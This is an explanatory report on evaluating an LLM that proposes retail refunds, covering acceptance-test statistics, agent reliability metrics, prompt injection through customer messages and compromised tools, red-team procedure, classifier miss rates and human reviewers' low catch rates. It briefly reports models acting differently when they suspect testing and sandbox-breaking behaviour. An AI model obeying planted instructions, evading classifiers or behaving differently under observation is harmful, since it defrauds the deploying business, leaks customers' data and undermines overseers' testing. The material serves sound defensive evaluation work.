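The easiest way to judge the model is to compare its proposals with what clerks decided. But if clerks get 3% of requests wrong, a model that made no mistakes would disagree with them in 30 cases out of 1,000, so the retailer could never use this comparison to show an error rate well below 3%. Having experts review the disagreements helps, but they would miss any case where the clerk and the model made the same mistake. The safest method is for two experienced people to decide each sampled request without seeing the earlier answers. If each person takes five minutes per request, a test of 1,274 requests takes about 212 hours in total.

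Because of that expense, the retailer might use a second language model as the judge. Suppose this judge performed as poorly as GPT-4 did in the blocks experiment described earlier, where it caught about 16% of invalid plans and wrongly rejected about 2% of valid ones. In a test of 1,000 proposals with 20 errors, it would flag about 3 of the errors and 18 of the correct proposals. The retailer would measure an error rate of 2.1%, close to the true rate of 2%, even though most of the flagged proposals were correct. If the refund model then made 100 errors in 1,000 proposals, the judge would flag only about 32 proposals, and the measured rate would be 3.2% when the true rate was 10%.

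A correction is possible if the retailer knows how good the judge is:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the figures above, this is (3.2 − 1.8) ÷ (15.6 − 1.8), or about 10%. Experts therefore still have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some where it accepted the proposal. Current models are surely better judges than GPT-4 was, but only such a check can show how much better they are on refund requests. A majority vote among several models cannot replace it because, as Zhao points out, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

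Samani and Atkeson add that the same output can pass one standard and fail another. A robot's plan may obey all the rules and still fail when the robot carries it out. Refusing a refund can follow the retailer's policy and still be unlawful. The experts therefore need to know which standard they are applying.

### How many cases to test

Suppose the retailer draws 299 requests at random from its operational profile, and the experts find no errors in the model's proposals. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the retailer may have been lucky. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 299 correct proposals in a row would be 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate.

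The number of clean cases needed for an upper bound of p is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answer. The retailer can combine this with the error rates that would keep it within 20 wrong decisions a month:

| Clerk's catch rate | Highest acceptable error rate | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 149 |
| 80% | 1% | 299 |
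| 50% | 0.4% | 748 |
| 15% | 0.235% | 1,274 |
| No review | 0.2% | 1,497 |

If a clerk catches 15% of errors instead of 80%, the test must be more than four times as long. It is then only 223 cases shorter than it would be if nobody checked the proposals. A retailer that has not measured its clerks would do well to plan for the test length required at the 15% catch rate.

Showing that serious failures occur in no more than 0.1% of cases would take 2,995 cases without one. Sampling soon becomes impractical for ruling out rarer failures, so it makes more sense to prevent them with ordinary software, such as a fixed limit on payments.

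### When some cases fail

A test that allows no failures can reject a model that meets the limit. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. The retailer can allow some failures if it tests more cases. To keep the upper bound at 1%, it needs 473 cases to allow one failure, 628 to allow two, and 1,049 to allow five. The same model has about a 57% chance of passing the 1,049-case test.

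The retailer has to choose one of these tests before it starts. Suppose it begins with 299 cases, extends the test to 473 when one fails, and extends it again to 628 when a second fails. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% should pass only 5% of the time, but this procedure gives it three chances to pass, which raises the rate to about 9%. Correcting the prompt after each failure and rerunning the same cases is worse, because the prompt has already been adjusted to get those cases right.

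When many cases fail, the upper bound matters more than the observed rate. If the retailer finds 20 errors in 1,000 proposals, its best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the upper bound is about 2.9%. A clerk who catches 90% of errors would keep the retailer within its limit if the rate were 2%, but would have to catch 93% if it were 2.9%. In an invented example from Zhao, a company will accept a customer-support model only if the upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5%. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should not accept the model yet. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, and a longer test could show this.

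### When cases are not independent

All these figures assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence, but refund requests often are not. If a batch of kettles leaks, sixty customers may send nearly the same message in a week. A model that handles one of these messages correctly will probably handle them all correctly, so sixty successes are little more evidence of reliability than one.

Survey statisticians use a rough correction for cases that come in groups. If each group has m cases and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, then n cases count as about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. If the retailer's 1,274 cases come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, they count as about 455 independent cases, and a clean run puts the upper bound at roughly 0.66% instead of 0.235%. The retailer would do better to spread its sample over many weeks and take one request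 from each customer or faulty batch, then weight the results to correct the mix of cases. Similarly, running the model ten times on each of 127 messages does not provide 1,270 independent cases.

The result also applies only to ordinary requests, not to deliberate attacks, and only to the system the retailer tested. If the model's instructions, the software around it or the records it can read change, the retailer needs to run a new test.

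### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Two models with the same error rate can be very different to work with. Rabanser and colleagues divide agent reliability into four dimensions, derived from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve scores between 0 and 1.

Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². A success rate of 0.9 gives 0.64, and a success rate of 0.5 gives 0, the lowest possible score. An agent that always fails scores 1, because its outcome is always the same. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has only a 43% chance (0.9<sup>8</sup>) of succeeding eight times in a row.

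When a model handles refund requests, consistent failures are easier for the retailer to deal with than random ones. If the model always misreads gift-card orders, the retailer can send those orders to staff. If it misreads one request in fifty at random, no rule can pick out the errors in advance, and two customers with identical complaints may get different answers. Running each test case several times helps the retailer tell the two kinds of failure apart, which it can't do by running each case once.

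Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which is rather few for estimating an agent's consistency. An agent with a true success rate of 0.9 will get all five runs right 59% of the time and receive a score of 1. Over many such tasks, its score would average about 0.71, when the correct value is 0.64. An agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The published scores describe the observed runs, but they somewhat overstate how consistent the agents would be in future runs.

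Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of dates and the names of data fields, and reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. The robustness score is accuracy under the new conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. When a model is very accurate, a high score can still mean many more errors. If the refund model is right in 98% of cases and has a robustness score of 0.9 for rewording, it would be right in about 88% of reworded cases, and its errors would rise from 200 a month to about 1,180.

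Predictability is whether the agent's own confidence indicates when it will fail. Its two parts are calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. An agent whose confidence was random would score 0.5.

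Rabanser and colleagues measure safety narrowly, by how often an agent breaks its rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm results. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, then subtract the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium-severity one 0.5 and a high-severity one 1. An agent scores 0.98 if it commits medium-severity violations in 4% of tasks or high-severity violations in 2%, so a retailer would want to see both the violation rate and the average severity. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters.

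### What tests of recent agents have found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 remaining τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA. They concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. On Princeton's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Three of the agents show how loosely these figures are connected:

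| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Highest accuracy | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Lowest accuracy | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The least accurate agent is more consistent than ten of the others, largely because it fails so regularly. The most accurate one is barely better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. Most agents did well when tools failed, but scores for handling rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. On τ-bench, the most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong, which is the failure the retailer is worried about.

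The newest models in the set (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. However, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, though reliability improved slightly on τ-bench.

Whether the gains are "small" depends partly on how one measures them. The least reliable agent falls 0.31 short of a perfect score and the most reliable falls 0.13 short, so more than half of the gap has closed, which could be a large improvement for somebody using the agent. The overall score is an equal-weighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and the researchers acknowledge that other choices are reasonable. They ran each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software and used GPT-4o to judge safety. The τ-bench sample has only 26 tasks, so even a model that completed all of them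 would have an upper bound of 11% on its error rate.

These doubts don't overturn the finding that one agent can be more accurate than another without being more reliable, since it rests on large differences between agents. The leaderboard is of little use for estimating how often a particular model would fail at refunds, but it can help a retailer decide which models to test and what to test besides accuracy. The retailer could run a hundred requests five times each, reword another hundred, and see what happens when the order database does not respond.

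Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that moderate reliability may be enough when a person approves every output, because that person can catch errors. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant even if it should not work alone. At the retailer, such an agent would make 1,000 errors a month. A clerk who caught 80% of them would let 200 through, ten times the limit. Their experiments did not include reviewers, so they provide no evidence of how well reviewers catch errors.

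### Whether the model's confidence can decide which cases a person sees

If a model's confidence scores showed when it was likely to be wrong, the retailer could let the high-confidence proposals through and have staff concentrate on the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction, or abstention, because the model in effect leaves the low-confidence cases undecided.

Good calibration is not enough to show which proposals a person should check. Suppose the refund model states 98% confidence in every proposal and is right 98% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether a proposal is right or wrong. It would also score 0.98 out of 1 on the measure Rabanser and colleagues use to summarise predictability, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. When errors are rare, a model can score highly on this measure even if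 its confidence is useless for identifying them, so the retailer should look at discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right proposals from wrong ones.

Across the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. Suppose the retailer sends the 2,000 proposals with the lowest confidence ratings each month to a careful reviewer. If the ratings were random, those 2,000 would contain 40 of the month's 200 errors. If the ratings of right and wrong proposals follow bell curves of equal width, the reviewed proposals would contain about 48 errors at a discrimination of 0.54 and about 107 at 0.75. Even at 0.75, about 93 errors would remain among the 8,000 unchecked proposals.

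On GAIA, most models could improve their accuracy somewhat by dropping the tasks they were least confident about, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did this particularly well. On τ-bench, nearly all the models were severely overconfident, and most did no better choosing tasks by confidence than at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to choose tasks this way. Rabanser and colleagues also report that discrimination on τ-bench has generally improved in recent models, which suggests progress from a very low starting point. With 26 tasks, a few more could change either result. Still, τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, is closer to the refund function, and its results are not very encouraging for the retailer.

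In these experiments, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Other methods include examining the model's internal probabilities, asking a separate model to judge, and training a program to predict failures from past examples. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-rating because suppliers of the leading models often do not reveal the internal probabilities, and the remaining methods cost more or require labelled examples. A retailer that has completed an acceptance test already has labelled examples, so it could try to predict failures from them.

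A simple rule for choosing which requests a person reviews may be enough. Sending all 500 gift-card orders to a person would put 150 of the 200 errors under review by checking 5% of requests. Selecting requests by the model's confidence, even if this worked as well as the top of the leaderboard's range, would mean checking 20% of requests to find 107 errors. A known weakness can be a better guide to where the errors are than the model's confidence, although confidence might still help to find some of the remaining 50.

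The retailer should choose its rule using one sample of requests and test it on another, because a threshold picked for working well on one sample will usually work less well afterwards. The proposals that skip review also need their own acceptance test. If 8,000 a month go through unchecked and no more than 20 may be wrong, their error rate must be at most 0.25%, even if the reviewer catches every error in the other 2,000. Showing that would take a sample of about 1,197 proposals that the model was confident about, all of which experts found to be right.

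## How to establish that the system is secure

An acceptance test on past refund requests can't show that the system is secure against fraudsters, because its results hold only if each kind of case stays about as common as it was, and fraudsters choose which cases to send. Suppose an odd phrase makes the model approve any claim, and appears by chance in one in a million honest messages. The retailer would receive such a message from an honest customer about once every eight years, and no test sample of a realistic size would contain one. But a fraudster who discovered the phrase could use it in every message.

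A repair protects less against attacks than against ordinary errors, because a fraudster can keep trying. If the retailer corrects how the model handles gift-card orders, those errors stay fixed, but an attacker whose method stops working looks for another. The retailer therefore needs evidence from people who are trying to make the system fail.

### How prompt injection works

The refund software combines the retailer's instructions, the order record and the customer's message into one block of text, the prompt, and gives it to the model. A planted line, such as the earlier one about staff having verified the claim, therefore reaches the model alongside the retailer's real instructions. The model should treat that line only as information about the case.

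*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, which a user types to the model, from indirect prompt injection, which arrives in an email, web page, support ticket or other outside material that the application feeds to the model. A refund request is closer to the indirect kind. The survey also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety policies. A fraudster doesn't need a jailbreak, because proposing refunds is the model's normal job, and a filter for harmful content would find nothing unusual in the result.

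Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Developers stopped SQL injection by telling the database which part of a query was command and which was data, so nothing a visitor typed could run. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no separate channel for commands. Developers can label the customer's message as data, or train the model to give priority to the retailer's instructions. These measures make an attack harder but do not create a boundary between commands and data. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker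 can word the same request in endless ways.

### Data leakage and tampered components

An attacker may want information instead of money. If the refund model can search every order and also drafts the reply to the customer, a planted instruction could put someone else's address into that reply. Natanzi and Tang point out that data can leak from several places, including the model's training, the prompt, the document store and the logs, and that defending one does not protect the others. They advise assuming that an outsider may recover the prompt. If the prompt includes a rule that claims under £20 need no photograph, the retailer should assume that fraudsters will learn the figure.

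An attack can also come through a part that the retailer did not build. Natanzi and Tang list tampered model files, add-ons and plug-ins among the possible routes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical case close to the refund function. An organisation connects a third-party scheduling tool to its customer-support agent without checking what the tool is allowed to do. An attacker then takes over the tool. The agent checked permissions only when it started, so it still treats the tool as trusted, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

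In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker uses a compromised tool to approve payments through a purchasing agent. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the agent's own identity. A retailer that relied on the logs to detect such an attack might detect it late. The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions, checking regularly that these are still sound, and rechecking permissions at every request.

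### What the system reads, reaches and changes

The assessment can start with a list of everything the model reads and who is able to write there. For the refund function it might look like this:

| What the model reads | Who can put text in it |
|---|---|
| The customer's message and attachments | Anyone with an account |
| The order record, including delivery notes | The customer, the courier and staff |
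| Parcel-tracking results | The courier company |
| The refund policy | Staff who can edit it |

The order record in the second row includes delivery notes that the customer wrote, and an instruction planted there works as well as one in a message. A retailer can easily miss this because it may think of the record as its own data.

The next question is what the model can access and change. David C suggests assuming that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and asking what the worst result would be. If the model can look up one order and write one proposal, the worst result is a false proposal and the leak of one order. If it can search the whole customer database and send emails, the worst result is a leak of the database.

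### Cutting permissions

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, a customer may see their own orders and ask for a refund, so a model that has read a customer's message should be able to do no more than that.

One way to follow the rule is to have the model fill in a form. It reads the message and records the order number, the item, and one reason from a fixed list. Ordinary software then applies the refund policy. A fraudster who takes control of the model can put false entries in the form, but could have done the same by lying on a web page. The retailer loses some flexibility because the form has no box for unusual complaints, which have to go to staff.

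Fixed limits on payment help in a similar way. Suppose the software pays only the original card, never more than the price paid, and only once per order. The fraudster with 300 false claims now needs 300 real orders. If 54 claims get past the clerk and each costs the retailer £100, the loss is limited to £5,400.

Limits given to the model in plain English are much weaker. Wang and colleagues observe that many agents receive their rules this way, and that an attacker may have compromised the model that has to obey them. Formal rules written by a model can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose generated rules covered only about 71% of the constraints needed.

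Permissions also tend to grow. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had in June 2026 written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A retailer that restricts its model at launch therefore has to check its permissions again some months later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. If a refund model could mark its own proposals as routine, an attacker could use it to avoid the clerk's review.

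### Commissioning an attack test

Once the retailer has cut the permissions, it can hire people to attack what remains, which security specialists call red teaming. They need a copy of the whole system, with invented customers and no real money, because the retailer's own software and instructions affect the result as much as the model does. They should know what defences are in place, since a patient attacker will work them out. Before the test, the retailer should write down what counts as a successful attack. It should count false proposals to pay, leaked addresses and uses of forbidden tools separately, because they do different amounts of damage.

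The retailer should count successful attacks before the clerk sees anything, because a reviewer offers weak protection against material disguised as harmless. In a study that Anthropic reported, most of the 1,053 paid testers approved even a plainly dangerous command.

Testing the system with its safeguards on and then off shows how much of its resistance to attack comes from the safeguards and how much from the model. Some safeguards are much more effective than others. Anthropic found that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. A retailer told only that "safeguards are in place" would not know whether the rate was 7.6% or 1.4%.

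Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the output of two new Anthropic models mentioned possibly being tested more often than that of any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testing the refund function with attacks hidden among ordinary messages, using believable names and order numbers, would reduce this problem.

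### One attempt and many attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. Over 300 attempts, it is 95%. To keep the chance over 100 attempts down to 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%. By the sample-size rule used for reliability, the retailer would need about 5,840 independent attempts with no successes to show a rate that low.

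Real attempts are not independent, and the published results show how much this matters. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the two newer models from TechFeed. The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
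|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark of 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, same newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The real figures are lower than the formula predicts, probably because the averages combine situations where nearly every attack fails with situations where attacks succeed easily. In the extreme case where an attack always works in one situation out of a hundred and never in the others, the average success rate is 1% no matter how many times the attack is repeated.

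An attack that succeeds on average once in a hundred attempts across many systems may work every time on one of them, such as a retailer's refund function. A low average is therefore less reassuring than it sounds to somebody who runs only one system. An attacker who learns from each failure also does better on later attempts than on the first. Test results should therefore show, for each scenario, how many attempts succeeded, how many it took to get the first success, and how often the successful attack worked again.

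The retailer can also make it harder to repeat an attack. If each account can make only three claims a month, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding per account each month. Requiring a real order for every claim makes extra accounts expensive. David C recommends logging enough to notice failed attempts, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works.

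### What the published figures can tell a deployer

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that report a model's tests and known weaknesses at release. These results help in choosing a model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in a comparison run by Gray Swan, a security company, attack success rates range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A retailer that chose a model on price and accuracy alone could get one anywhere in that range.

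The success rate of attacks on a single model can also vary widely with the setting and the route of attack. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of single attempts in the benchmark of 28 scenarios. VentureBeat reports a rate of 7.03% for an adaptive attacker in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, and in a browser the rate was about 31% before safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. The second rate, about 75 times the first, is the relevant one for refund requests.

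The newest models generally resist prompt injection better. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes. But in tests of agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. Such requests come from users with bad intentions, such as a dishonest employee at the retailer, and need a separate test.

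Security does not always improve from one model to the next. An analysis published by Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this quietly in the system card, under a reassuring headline. It found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Cheaper models need particular attention because a company with 10,000 requests a month has a reason to use one. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, largely matched the larger models in some tests but resisted prompt injection less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's benchmark. Most of its weakness there was in operating graphical interfaces, which a refund function does not need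 to do.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation of prompt injection against two coding agents, its own Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, was part of the case for making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, an automated classifier decides whether each action may go ahead, instead of the user.

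Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times against each model. Outside the test, a successful attack would have led to irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Product and model | Permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% (none of 720 for any model) |
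| Claude Code with the latest Claude models, on average | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

If all 720 runs were independent, zero successes would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, much like ten runs of the refund model on one message. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper bound is about 4%. The right bound is presumably somewhere between. If 4% of scenarios were vulnerable, an attacker who tried 50 different ones would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked.

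Both bounds also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so no model in the table faced an attacker who was adapting to it. This makes the comparison between products fair, but a determined attacker would be harder for all of them to resist.

The table is weak evidence that auto mode itself stops prompt injection. The Claude models resisted almost every attack even with permission checks bypassed, so the classifier had hardly anything left to catch. In Codex, where there was more to catch, Auto-review cut successful attacks by about two thirds.

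The comparison between the two companies calls for some caution because one of them commissioned it. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. In addition, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. Even so, the gap between 0% and 5.83% on the same attacks is too large to be luck.

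### Apollo Research's retest

The same announcement describes a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and counted how many the auto mode classifier missed. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

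The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had studied and those it had not. Among the unstudied attacks, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of these attacks, the new one would have missed nearly 8%, so most of the improvement seems to be real and not the result of memorising Apollo's examples. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weak points.

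Anthropic writes that it "worked with" Apollo but does not state who paid. Anthropic also wrote the account of both tests itself, and it had a product decision to defend. The procedure is still worth copying. The retailer's testers could keep half of their successful attacks secret, let the retailer repair the system using the other half, and then try the secret ones. Without that last step, the retailer could easily mistake a patch that only blocks thirty particular messages for a better defence.

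Wang and colleagues found in April 2026 that none of 21 agent products used a model to check whether each action fitted what the user wanted. Auto mode now does roughly that, so this finding is out of date. Their warning that an attacker may also fool the checking model still applies, given a miss rate of 7%.

### Whether the problem can be removed

David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Organisations can reduce how often prompt injection succeeds and how much harm it does, but they should be wary of any product advertised as stopping it.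 If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, that system may be a poor use for a language model.

The strongest evidence against this view is how fast the rates have fallen. Opus 5 went through 129 browser scenarios without a failure, while attacks on its predecessor had succeeded about 31% of the time before safeguards. A low enough rate would be as good as a cure for many purposes. Banks, for example, tolerate card fraud that they have never eliminated. But passing 129 scenarios is compatible with a vulnerability in up to 2.3% of similar ones, and no number of passed tests can guarantee security for every possible input, as the fix for SQL injection did. The rate may therefore become tolerable for a refund function whose losses have a fixed limit, but stay intolerable for an agent that could empty the company's bank account in one step.

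The joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May assumes that organisations don't have a complete fix, though it takes no position on whether one is possible. It states that controls on what goes into a model can "partially mitigate" common risks. It advises organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, until testing methods and standards mature.

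The six agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and considering simpler solutions for repetitive work. A strict reading would rule out the refund function, which moves money and reads home addresses. A retailer could answer that its model is given one order at a time, fills in a form and cannot issue payments. An agent with a login to the payments system would be much harder to defend.

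## How many of a model's errors human reviewers catch

Researchers measure a catch rate by planting errors in a system's output, or using known errors, and counting how many the reviewers stop. In experiments with AI agents in 2026, average catch rates ranged from about 14% to 60%. The refund clerk would need to catch 90% of errors to stay within the retailer's limit of 20 wrong decisions a month. No group of reviewers in these experiments came close to 90% unless a failed test had already exposed the error.

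### Automation bias

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated automation bias in simulated flight. They gave students a flight task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had it did worse at monitoring than those who had only the gauges. They missed events that the computer failed to report (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations even when the gauges contradicted them (errors of commission). A clerk makes an error of commission by approving a model's refusal of a refund when the order record shows that the customer is owed one.

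*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies from the past decade. Earlier researchers mostly attributed automation bias to excessive trust or divided attention. Romeo and Conti found that it also depends on reviewers' professional expertise, their knowledge of AI, and how hard the output is to verify. Explanations from the system don't reliably reduce the bias. Very technical or misleading explanations can increase unwarranted trust, particularly among less experienced staff.

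Whether people defer to a machine more than to another person is less clear. *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) describes experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants. Participants showed no sign of following an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that teachers corrected wrong marks less accurately when they believed AI had set them, but only when the marks were too harsh. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. They saw identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, randomly labelled as set by a person or by an AI system, and could have worked out the right mark with one subtraction. Silicon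 Canals reports that when the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if they believed a person had set it and 1.58 points if they believed AI had. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the corrected marks were off by 1.93 and 1.81 points respectively, and the label made no detectable difference.

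The teachers therefore stayed close to whatever mark they saw, and the AI label made this somewhat worse for harsh marks. A second clerk checking a colleague's refund proposals would probably miss many errors too. A wrongful refusal is the retailer's equivalent of a harsh mark, so the clerk may be worst at catching the errors that hurt customers. These inferences are tentative because they rest on one experiment on marking. The experiment also measured distance in points, so it doesn't provide a catch rate for the retailer's formula.

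### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic published the largest recent experiment on agents in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

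The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier behind Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This suggests fatigue or habit but isn't conclusive, because Anthropic does not report how many testers had seen 50 prompts or whether the command appeared at a random point. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, still lists the weakening of review over many requests as a hypothesis for others to test.

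### What the testers added to the automated check

An organisation that has both an automated check and a reviewer needs to know how many errors the reviewer catches that the check misses. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
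|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone would have stopped 937 commands (89.0%), and the check and the testers together would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If they had been as good at spotting these as they were at spotting the others, they would have stopped about 17, for a total of 90.6%. The commands that the software classified as harmless seem to have looked harmless to people too. A retailer that installs an automated check before the clerk's review therefore can't use the clerk's old catch rate to calculate how many errors get through. It has to measure the clerk's catch rate on the errors that the check misses.

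### Whether the result applies outside the experiment

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and a mistake would have done them no harm. They may have been less careful than programmers whose own files were at risk. But programmers at work have deadlines and no vendor watching them, which may make them less careful than the testers.

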